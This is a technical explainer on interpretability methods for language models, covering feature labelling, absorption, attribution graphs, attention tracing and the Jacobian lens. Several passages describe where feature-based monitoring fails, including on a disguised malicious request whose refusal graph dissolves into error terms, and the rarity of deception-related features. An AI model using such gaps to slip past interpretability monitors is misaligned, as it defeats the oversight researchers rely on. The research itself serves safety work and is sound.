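Before the researchers had the maps, they labelled the features from ordinary text examples and, by their own account, made "numerous mistakes". They took a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to be a feature for sums ending in 5, because numbers ending in 5 kept appearing in the texts after it activated. They had trouble telling apart features for approximate sizes that covered wider or narrower ranges. They also couldn't always tell whether a feature responded only to certain numbers or whether those numbers were common in their texts.

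An idealised feature that is on exactly when the first number ends in 6 and the second in 9 illustrates the first mistake. It is on for 100 of the 10,000 sums. All 100 end in 5, so under the label "the sum ends in 5" its specificity is 100 per cent. But 1,000 sums end in 5, so its sensitivity is only 10 per cent. No number of examples with the feature on would have exposed the error. Checking which output words the feature promotes wouldn't have helped either, because a lookup feature for 6 and 9 directly promotes numbers ending in 5.

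Even a complete map covers only the inputs that were tested. Lindsey and colleagues found the same lookup feature active in a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. It was also active in academic citations, including one where the model had to predict the publication year for volume 36 of the journal Polymer. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The description "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" therefore also fits the feature's activity in text very different from the prompts used to make the map, where few people would think to look for addition.

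A feature's list of output words is also not enough to determine what the feature does. Given the line of code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", Claude correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 still push towards the answer 9, but they also activate later features that use the 9 as an intermediate result.

### Splitting and absorption

Concepts in addition are clearly defined, but in other areas a concept that seems natural to a person may not have a feature of its own. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and looked for a general feature for saying "during", which would be active on all twelve. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts, and the larger the cross-layer transcoder, the less general its features tended to be.

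In **feature splitting**, a network learns several narrow features in place of one broad one. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks, with no feature for punctuation in general. Each narrow feature may be perfectly specific, but none is sensitive to the whole concept. This can be a problem for anyone monitoring a model with one feature, because the feature covers only some of the cases its label suggests.

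In **feature absorption**, a broad feature exists but stays off for some of the cases it should cover. In another example from *Tree SAE*, a feature for female names is on for "Mary" and "Jane" but off for "Lily", because "Lily" has its own feature. Ameisen and colleagues mention a possible feature for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". The exceptions are often the most common cases, which makes absorption harder to anticipate than splitting.

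Absorption comes from the way that training rewards having few active features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) sets out a proof, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose the model represents a female name as (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the name is Lily, so that Lily is (1, 1). A sparse autoencoder with two features could learn either of these pairs of output directions:

| | First feature | Second feature | Active for "Mary" | Active for "Lily" |
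|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | First | Both |
| With absorption | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | First | Second only |

Both pairs reproduce every name exactly. On a set of 100 female names, ten of them Lily, the first pair has 110 activations and the second has 100. The second pair therefore has a lower penalty on active features, so training favours it, although a person would have chosen the first. The same review reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35 in a broad comparison of sparse autoencoders, with higher rates in those that had more features or stricter limits on how many could be active. These rates depend on a separately trained detector for each concept, which may draw the concept's boundaries differently from the model.

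A smaller second network reduces splitting, but it also captures less of what the model computes. Ameisen and colleagues instead grouped related features by hand. In one of their prompts, three features were active on "Digital", each for the word in different contexts or with different capitalization. They treated the three as one because it mattered only that the word began with D. Grouping makes a single answer easier to follow, but it takes a lot of work and discards the differences between grouped features. A different prompt may also need different groups.

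### Labels written by another model

Nobody can study 30 million features by hand, so researchers have a language model write most of the labels. The procedure, which is now fairly standard, goes as follows:

1. Collect passages in which the feature is on, and mark the tokens where it is active.
2. Give them to a language model and ask for a short description of what they have in common.
3. Give the description to a second model, along with new passages from which the activations have been removed, and ask it to predict where the feature is on.
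4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

The third step has several versions. In detection, the second model predicts whether the feature is on anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the feature is on for a few highlighted words. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more demanding version, in which the second model predicts the activation values, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real values.

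*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports the cost of labeling one set of 540 features and scoring the labels. GPT-4.1 wrote each label from the feature's 40 strongest examples, which cost about $5 in total. Scoring used 100 passages per feature for detection and 100 for fuzzing, and cost about $45. At those rates, labeling 30 million features would cost about $280,000 and scoring the labels another $2.5 million, so many labels in large public collections have probably never been thoroughly tested.

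A high score can also be misleading, depending on the passages in the test. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes a hypothetical feature that is active on only 0.01 per cent of tokens, in mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles. A random sample of text will probably contain neither. A label that mentions only Socrates would then pass, because the second model would correctly predict "off" throughout.

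Most researchers avoid this by making half of the test passages ones in which the feature is on. But if the other half is random text, the test is too easy on broad labels. Suppose a feature is on only for dogs and its label is "animals". Few random passages mention an animal, so the second model will make few mistakes. Passages about cats would expose the problem. For this reason, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds harder negatives, which are passages in which the feature is off but another feature with a similar output direction is on. The paper also gives the labelling model five examples from each quarter of the activation range in addition to the ten strongest, and has two different models test each other's labels.

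With good labels, people can do well at telling passages that activate a feature from similar ones that don't. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), annotators read a feature's label and two passages on similar subjects, then chose which one activated the feature. With labels from the best of the methods compared, they chose correctly for an average of 43.67 out of 50 features, compared with 25 expected from guessing. A real audit is harder because nobody has already narrowed the choice to two passages.

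A single label can't be right for a component that does several jobs. *FADE* (2025) describes a feature that is active on names such as "Bernstein" and "Brittney", on the word "is" in certain contexts, and on some patterns in computer code. One labelling method described the names and another included the word "is", so each label was accurate for part of what the feature does.

Such features may matter more than their number suggests. Zhang and Wang measured what they call a feature's dominance, its share of the total activation on an input:

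dominance of feature i = |activation of i| / (sum of |activation| over all features)

They examined hundreds of sparse autoencoders with thousands of features each. In a typical autoencoder, the ten most often active features accounted for 7.8 per cent of the activation on an input, and in some autoencoders they accounted for over 30 per cent. The most dominant features were systematically harder to interpret than the rest, and more of them duplicated one another. An average score that counts every feature equally therefore overstates how much of a typical input the labels explain. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels for their own graphs but generally found labels written by people more reliable.

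### How often well-labelled features miss their concept

When a feature is off on a text that fits its label, the label may be too broad, or the feature may miss cases it should cover. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, separated these two problems by leaving the label out of the test. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated a feature and asked it to write ten new, similar ones. They defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it. When they included an automatically generated label in the request in early trials, the new passages activated the feature less often, apparently because some labels were too general.

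They tested a set of about a million features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on the usual automatic test, 82 (about 6 per cent) were on for at most half of the new passages that should have activated them, and 23 were on for at most a fifth. The correlation between automatic scores and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a researcher who wants to rely on a feature has to check both.

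GPT-4.1-mini may have written poor imitations, so human judges assessed a mixture of passages without knowing where each came from. They called 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate their features "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83 per cent of those that had activated them. They judged only one of the 62 failures to be unrelated.

Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in sets of 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in sets of a million. It was higher in sets that allowed more features to be active at once. Splitting and absorption would produce both patterns. Larger Matryoshka autoencoders were also less sensitive than smaller ones, although they are designed to keep broad features alongside narrow ones.

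These averages are probably too favourable, because Tian and colleagues left out features that were on fewer than 15 times in two million tokens and features that often switched off when the passage was cut to about 20 tokens. These exclusions removed 79 per cent of the features in the sets of a million. The remaining features are common and need little context, but someone looking for signs of deception, for example, would probably want rare features that depend on a lot of context.

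### The same meaning in another language

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested features of Gemma 3 27B whose Neuronpedia labels described a subject or a meaning. The test changed the language or just the alphabet of a sentence while keeping its meaning the same. Serbian is convenient for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other without loss.

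Karne took 300 sentences from news, children's books and travel guides, and for each one selected the features that were on at the last token of both the English original and a Russian paraphrase. A feature that survives so large a change of wording and script is very likely to depend on meaning. The table shows how often these features were off when the same sentence appeared in another form, at four of the model's 62 layers:

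| Form of the sentence | Layer 16 | Layer 31 | Layer 40 | Layer 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English paraphrase | 14.8% | 9.2% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| Russian original | 16.6% | 13.7% | 15.6% | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin alphabet | 20.8% | 20.4% | 22.2% | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic alphabet | 21.3% | 22.6% | 25.9% | 34.6% |

A feature labelled "Olympic athletes", for example, was on for a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in three of the four forms but off in Serbian Cyrillic, which a reader could not have predicted from the label. The order of the rows matches the likely amount of each kind of text in the model's training data. In a large public collection of web pages, English is the main language of 40 to 45 per cent of pages, Russian of 6 to 7 per cent and Serbian of under 0.3 per cent. Most of the Serbian text is probably in the Latin alphabet.

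Karne chose features that were already on for the English and Russian versions, which somewhat inflates the gap between English and Serbian. This choice doesn't affect the comparison between the two alphabets, which is the stronger evidence. Karne also recorded only the last token of each sentence, so a feature counted as a miss may have been on earlier in the sentence, or a more general feature may have taken its place.

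The miss rates hardly depend on the labels. Karne got nearly the same results with labels from two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite, and including the features whose labels did not describe meaning made no clear difference. The features themselves are less sensitive in Serbian, so a better label could at most warn people about it. Karne suggests that labelling programs draw their examples from several languages, or flag features that respond differently to equivalent texts, but has not yet tested either idea.

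## Tracing active features through one answer

A list of the features active on a prompt, even with perfect labels, doesn't show how the model got from the prompt to its answer. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the active features in Claude 3.5 Haiku include ones for Dallas, for Texas and for saying "Austin". The model might have worked out the state from the city and then the capital from the state, or it might have memorised that "Austin" tends to follow "Dallas" and "capital", in which case the Texas features made no difference to the answer. To tell which happened, researchers need to know how much each feature contributed to each later one. They collect these contributions in an **attribution graph**.

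### Building a model in which contributions add up

Contributions are hard to calculate in the original model because the effect of one input to an MLP depends on all its other inputs. Anthropic's researchers therefore start with a **replacement model**, in which the cross-layer transcoder's predictions replace the MLP outputs and attention works as usual. This model gave the same most likely next token as the 18-layer original on about 50 per cent of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80 per cent. Even so, researchers can't explain the original's answer using a replacement that often gives a different one.

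For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore build a **local replacement model**, with three further changes:

1. At every layer and token position, they add an error term, equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the features' prediction of it.
2. They fix all the attention weights at the values from the original run.
3. They fix the normalisation. Most models divide each vector by a measure of its size before a block reads it, and the researchers hold this divisor at its original value.

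The local replacement model then has exactly the same activations and output as the original model on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are good, because the error terms supply whatever the features missed, so even a transcoder with useless features would match. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that the match holds for only one prompt, because the error terms are specific to the input. Ameisen and colleagues compare the method to approximating a curve near one point.

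After these changes, the only non-linear step left is each feature's own threshold, so the total input to a feature is a sum of separate contributions.

### The edges of the graph

The graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens. A feature that is active at two positions has two nodes. The edge from a source s to a target t is

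edge(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s → t) is the amount that each unit of this activation adds to the target's input. To calculate w, software follows the source's output directions along every route to the target that doesn't pass through another feature. Some routes run straight along the residual stream, and others go through attention heads. The software then multiplies the vector that arrives by the direction the target's encoder detects, coordinate by coordinate, and adds the results.

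Here is an example with invented numbers. A "Texas" feature at the last token has a threshold of 2 and receives four inputs:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" feature | 4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| "state" feature | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "country" feature | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Error term | | | 0.4 |

The edges add up to 3.2, which is above the threshold, so the Texas feature has an activation of 3.2. That number is a(s) for the edges from the Texas feature to later features. Without the Dallas feature, the total would be 0.8, so the Texas feature would be off.

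The weight w of 0.6 might be the product of the attention weight a head gives "Dallas", 0.3, and a match of 2 between what the head delivers and what the Texas feature detects. If the same head gave "Dallas" an attention weight of only 0.1 in another sentence, w would fall to 0.2, the total would be 1.6, and the Texas feature would be off. An edge therefore applies only to the prompt being traced.

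To measure how much a feature matters to the final answer, Ameisen and colleagues combine the edges along each path. They drop the minus signs and divide each edge by the total input to its target. The inputs to Texas then total 4.4, and Dallas supplies 2.4/4.4, or 55 per cent. If Texas supplies 50 per cent of the input to a "say Austin" feature, and that feature supplies 40 per cent of the input to the output token, the path has a strength of 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.11. A feature's **influence** is the sum of the strengths of all its paths to the output. If the table A holds the shares for single edges, then

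B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other, because A² covers the paths of two edges, A³ those of three, and so on. Influence doesn't show whether a feature promoted the answer or opposed it, since the calculation ignores signs.

In Haiku's real graph for this prompt, the Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". A direct path also runs from Dallas to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model used both the two-step inference and a shortcut.

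### Completing an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues gave the 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with "DAG". The model's vocabulary has a special token for capital letters, so the prompt ends with an opening bracket, the capitals token and "n". The answer is a single token, "dag", so the model has to work out all three letters before writing any of them.

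Starting from the prompt, the main steps in the graph are:

1. Features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" are active at those words.
2. Attention heads carry information from each word to the last token. There it activates features for saying the word's first letter in the right place, such as D at the start or A in the middle.
3. The features for D and A contribute to a group for saying "DA" followed by another letter. These groups and the one for G promote a "say DAG" feature. For "Analytics", the later steps all take place in layer 13 or above.
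4. The "say DAG" feature raises the score of the output token. Each of the three words also has a direct edge to the output, through attention alone.

Two more groups of features raise the score of "dag". One is active inside acronyms and the other on an N that begins an acronym, which helps explain why the model doesn't write the N again. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph can't show because they fixed the attention weights. They checked the main paths by reversing groups of features, and these tests mostly supported the graph.

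### Pruning the graph and grouping its nodes

The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To shrink it, software ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps the top ones that together account for about 80 per cent of the total influence. It then keeps the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the influence in the reduced graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues say they chose these thresholds by hand and that they are arbitrary, but *circuit-tracer* uses the same ones by default.

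They measure what a graph leaves out with a **completeness score**. For each node, they calculate the share of its input that comes from nodes in the graph other than error terms, then average these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence. A pruned node counts as an error. The table shows the scores for another acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG":

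| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 raises completeness by 0.12, but the last 99 nodes raise it by only 0.04. A person can read 55 nodes in a reasonable time, but at that size nearly a third of the input to the important nodes is missing.

The **replacement score** is stricter. It is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the words of the prompt rather than to an error term. For the text "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the graph made from cross-layer features scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The graph made from per-layer transcoders scored almost the same for completeness, 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement.

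Longer paths probably account for much of the difference. If 80 per cent of the input is known at every step, a two-step path keeps 64 per cent and a four-step path keeps 41. On the "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" prompt, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 with per-layer ones.

Pruning can also make up for a transcoder with too many active features. In August 2025, researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a joint replication of the method on open models. Based on tests on GPT-2, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues recommend training a transcoder with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

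A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar nodes by hand into **supernodes**, such as the three "Digital" features in the acronym example. Members of a supernode should promote one another and affect later nodes in the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

Researchers who group features by hand can be swayed by what they hope to find. The published diagrams show only selected groups and omit dull but necessary features, such as those that identify a sum as a mathematics problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output these diagrams explain. As a safeguard, Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groups before looking at any intervention results.

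Later researchers have tried to automate this step. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that clusters the neurons in a graph and uses a language model to describe each cluster from its inputs and the outputs it contributes to. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering method, which works on finished graphs and aims to reduce manual labelling.

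### Rhyme words before the line begins

In the rhyming example, Haiku's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Tracing back from "rabbit" led to features that were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. Features at "it" had activated features there for the rhyme with "it", which in turn had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to features for saying "rabbit" at the end of the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

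The planned word also affected the middle of the line. In a separate graph for the word "like", the same "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which promoted "like". A comparison describing hunger can naturally end with "a starving rabbit".

The researchers tested where the plan was located by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding "green" at one token at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. They then added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70 per cent of cases. These experiments are strong evidence that the features at the line break can determine the rhyme, but weaker evidence that Haiku usually plans, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they looked at. In the other poems, the transcoder may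 have lacked the right features or the model may have improvised.

Results from open models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words rhyming with "night". Across 100 couplets with that rhyme, it was regularly active at the line break after the first line, but not after the second, where no rhyme remains to plan. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not active at line breaks, and steering there did not change the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen studied the Qwen 3 models and argue that planning becomes stronger as models get larger, but in couplets they found little planning until near the end of the line.

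A feature can be active early without having an effect then. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore uses two definitions. A position has a "planning-compatible representation" if a classifier can predict the coming rhyme much better from the vector there than from vectors at other positions. It is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing that vector with one from a run with a different rhyme substantially shifts the output towards the different rhyme.

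The choice of transcoder can also affect the result. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports tests of seven combinations of model and cross-layer transcoder. The steering effect varied by up to six orders of magnitude, depending on the transcoder rather than the model. The paper also notes that researchers usually pick features that promote a rhyme word, so they can detect a plan only if those features reveal it. A weak result on an open model may therefore be due to the features available for it.

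### Known names and features that are off

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku produced an apology stating that it could find no record of him. No well-known athlete has that name. Lindsey and colleagues traced the start of the apology to a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant lacks information or questions a user's premise. Features active for almost any question to the assistant contribute directly to this group, so declining to answer seems to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names also contribute to it.

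Haiku does answer the same question about Michael Jordan, with "Basketball". In that run, features for known names and known answers suppress the "can't answer" group. The following invented numbers show the effect on one "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 1:

| Input | Michael Batkin | Michael Jordan |
|---|---|---|
| From features for questions to the assistant | 5 | 5 |
| From features for unfamiliar names | 2 | 0 |
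| From features for known names and answers | 0 | −8 |
| Total | 7 | −3 |
| State of the feature | On | Off |

An ordinary attribution graph includes only active features. A graph for the Jordan prompt could therefore show how "Michael Jordan" leads to "basketball", but it would have no node for the "can't answer" feature and no edge with the −8, so it would omit the step that allowed the model to answer.

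Researchers can't add every inactive feature to the graph, because there are tens of millions of them. Lindsey and colleagues instead compared pairs of prompts that differed in whether the name was known, and considered features that were active in at least one prompt of the pair. They then calculated the inputs to the "can't answer" features in the Jordan run, where those features were off or only weakly active. This method also relies on a contrast, but uses it to choose nodes for a graph rather than to rank units. It works only if the researcher already suspects which comparison matters. Ameisen and colleagues suggested a more general search for inactive features that would switch on if a single active feature were ablated, but they hadn't developed it.

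The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical". But activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to make the model decline, and most of the effects required activations far above their usual level. The features they found are probably only part of the mechanism.

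The same circuit may explain some false answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Several known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognised the name without having the answer. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

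### What fixed attention leaves out

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced the method's public release, described the graphs as only "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. One large gap comes from fixing the attention weights. The graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to one token rather than another.

A graph can fail to show how the model chose its answer. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model chose B. In the graph, the main source of this answer was a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". The graph did not show how the model selected 1945, because it did so through attention. The researchers used other methods to find three features that seemed to mark correct answers, and interventions showed that these features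 affected the model's choice.

The same problem appears in a much simpler text: "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". The graph doesn't show why the model attended to that word and not to "visiting".

### Tracing attention back to features

In July 2025 Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, described a way to fill part of this gap. An attention head decides where to attend by computing a score for each pair of tokens. If q is the vector at the token that is looking for information and k is the vector at a token it might attend to, then

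score = (W_Q · q) · (W_K · k)

where W_Q and W_K are tables of weights that belong to the head. The researchers use sparse autoencoders to write q and k as sums of features. They can then multiply out the brackets, and the score becomes a sum over pairs of features:

contribution of features i and j = a(i) × a(j) × (W_Q · v(i)) · (W_K · v(j))

Here a is a feature's activation and v is its direction. The index i refers to features at the first token, and j to features at the second. Other terms cover the autoencoders' errors and a constant. The researchers call these contributions **QK attributions** because the two vectors are called the query and the key.

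Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for "a multiple-choice answer comes next" has an activation of 2 at the end of the prompt, and a "correct answer" feature has an activation of 3 at "1945". If their directions match with a strength of 0.5 in some head, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5, or 3, to that head's score for "1945". The constant might add 1.2 through the same "correct answer" feature, for a total of 4.2. Attention weights are proportional to e^score. If the two wrong answers score 0 and there are no other tokens, "1945" gets e^4.2/(e^4.2 + 1 + 1), or 97 per cent of the attention.

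Tracing features also requires knowing which attention heads carried each edge. If two features are ten layers apart in a model with 32 heads per layer, information can pass through any head or skip attention at each layer, which gives 33¹⁰ possible routes, or more than a quadrillion. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers, so each edge can pass through at most one head at a time. They can then calculate each head's share of the edge, which they call its **head loading**. However, this method loses the linear contributions through MLPs that transcoders provide, so the MLP contributions it calculates may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt.

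On the multiple-choice question, a fairly small set of attention heads carried the edges to "B". Features for correct answers always drew these heads' attention, and did so more strongly when the prompt asked for a choice between options. When the researchers suppressed these features on option B and added them to A or C, the model's answer changed accordingly.

The model used two sets of attention heads on the "Aunt Sally" text. At "Sally", one set brought in the information that the preceding word was "Aunt". The attention scores of these heads came mainly from features for first names at "Sally" and for titles at "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the other set attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of the most important heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common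 names for aunts.

Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They expected the model to recall the colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear sign of this. Some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and others when they did not, as with "red". Changing the colour features in the input to these heads from yellow to red was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads played similar roles in checking 18 + 5 = 23. With so few examples, the researchers conclude only tentatively that these heads check whether two things agree.

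QK attributions explain attention scores better than final attention weights. A token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores, so a head may attend to "1945" partly because something lowered the score of "1865". The attribution data includes negative contributions, but someone still has to find the important ones by hand.

### Paths that end at an error term

Kamath and colleagues could not fully explain how the model marked 1945 as correct. The "correct answer" features received input from features for the end of the war, both at "1945" and in the question, but error terms hid how the information moved between them.

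Error terms are the other large gap in attribution graphs. They contribute to later nodes but have no incoming edges and no readable meaning, so a path that reaches one stops there. In an extreme example from Ameisen and colleagues, someone used misspellings and random capital letters to disguise a request for a malicious program that searches for passwords. Haiku refused, but almost every node on the disguised words in the graph was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the features behind the refusal back to anything in the request.

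A transcoder learns from ordinary text, so it is likely to do badly on text as odd as this. That is a serious weakness for safety research, where unusual prompts are often the ones that matter. The problem extends beyond odd prompts. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases on open models there were too many error nodes to trace the important paths.

### Replacing attention as well

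Other researchers have tried to replace the attention blocks with something easier to interpret, as transcoders do for MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, a network trained to predict the output of an attention block. It has many more heads than the original block but uses only a few at each token, and each head writes in a single direction. A Lorsa head can therefore serve as a node in a graph, with an activation and a label, like a transcoder feature.

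The research group OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders and calls the results Complete Replacement Models. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could make graphs of this kind for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention node, the site lists the pairs of features that contributed most to its score. Anyone with a browser can now see the missing part of the graph, though only for a small model. Kamath and colleagues had also considered replacing attention, but found that errors accumulated across layers until error terms dominated the graph.

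Another approach is to change the model being studied. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model attend to fewer tokens. On ten graphs, explaining 90 per cent of an edge's strength took 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens and 3.4 times fewer heads than in ordinary GPT-2. But these graphs describe the retrained model, which may not work in the same way as the original.

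Researchers have also extended the original method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 4B, which accepts images as well as text, and human experts derive the final circuit from each graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts it to diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in steps, so each graph covers a single step.

### From one prompt to many

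Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces" because each one shows what a model did on a single input. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. They also warn that transcoders can break up a structure that the model uses as a whole. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add by rotating it. The graphs instead show separate lookup features for particular pairs of digits, though both descriptions may predict the same answers.

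For a more general picture, Ameisen and colleagues calculated a fixed weight V between two features from the transcoder's own parameters, using only the direct route along the residual stream. The largest of these weights were often meaningless. With millions of features sharing one residual stream, two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together, so that the connection never has any effect. The researchers therefore adjusted each weight by how often and how strongly the two features are active at the same time:

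adjusted weight(i → j) = V(i → j) × (average of a(i) × a(j)) / (average of a(j))

If the features are never active together, the top of the fraction is zero and the connection disappears. With these weights, Lindsey and colleagues found that general harmful-request features receive input from features for many specific kinds of harm. But the adjustment also removes connections through which one feature always keeps another switched off. For example, if a known-name feature always fully suppressed a "can't answer" feature, the two would never be active together, so the adjusted weight between them would be zero.

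## Reading the middle layers as words

To make an attribution graph, researchers need a second network to supply the features, and they need a label for every feature in the graph. They can study a run with fewer resources by translating the residual stream directly into words, without a second network.

At the end of a run, the model multiplies its final vector by a table of weights called the unembedding matrix, W_U, to get a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The **logit lens** applies the same matrix to a vector from a middle layer, skipping the layers after it, and lists the tokens with the highest scores.

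The logit lens relies on a direction meaning the same thing in every layer. This is roughly true for late layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, but often false for earlier ones. Suppose the final layer represents "spider" as (1, 0) and "the" as (0, 1). If a middle layer represents "spider" as (0, 1), and later layers turn that into (1, 0), the logit lens will decode the middle-layer vector as "the".

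### The averaged Jacobian

In July 2026, Anthropic published a correction for this, called the **Jacobian lens** or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in one vector changes after a small change to each number in another. Here it relates the residual stream at a middle layer to the one at the end. In the spider example, the Jacobian turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), which W_U then decodes correctly.

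The Jacobian differs from one prompt to the next, so the researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like that used in training. If h(ℓ, t) is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, then

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over all the prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Including later positions lets the lens pick up words the model might write further on, as well as the next one. To read a vector h from layer ℓ, software computes

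readout = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If J(ℓ) left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens.

Averaging over prompts separates what a vector tends to make the model say from its effect in a single prompt. Suppose strengthening a "spider" direction raises the score of "spider" by 0.5 in each of ten prompts. In one of them, which asks how many legs a spider has, it also raises the score of "8" by 2. The Jacobian for that prompt alone would translate the direction as "8". Averaged over all ten, the effect on "8" is only 0.2, so the translation is "spider".

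An older method, the tuned lens, also uses one table per layer, but researchers train it to predict the model's output. It tends to skip the intermediate steps. On a prompt where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the layers. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but below 58 per cent it produced fragments such as "vah". (Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of depth, so "layer 38" means 38 per cent of the way through.)

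On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered more of the steps than either alternative. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets, and Gurnee and colleagues still consider the logit lens very useful in practice. Ten prompts were enough for the J-lens to beat both.

### Counting to five

A J-lens readout is a grid with a ranked list of words for each token position and layer. In one example, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", and the model wrote out the numbers from one to five.

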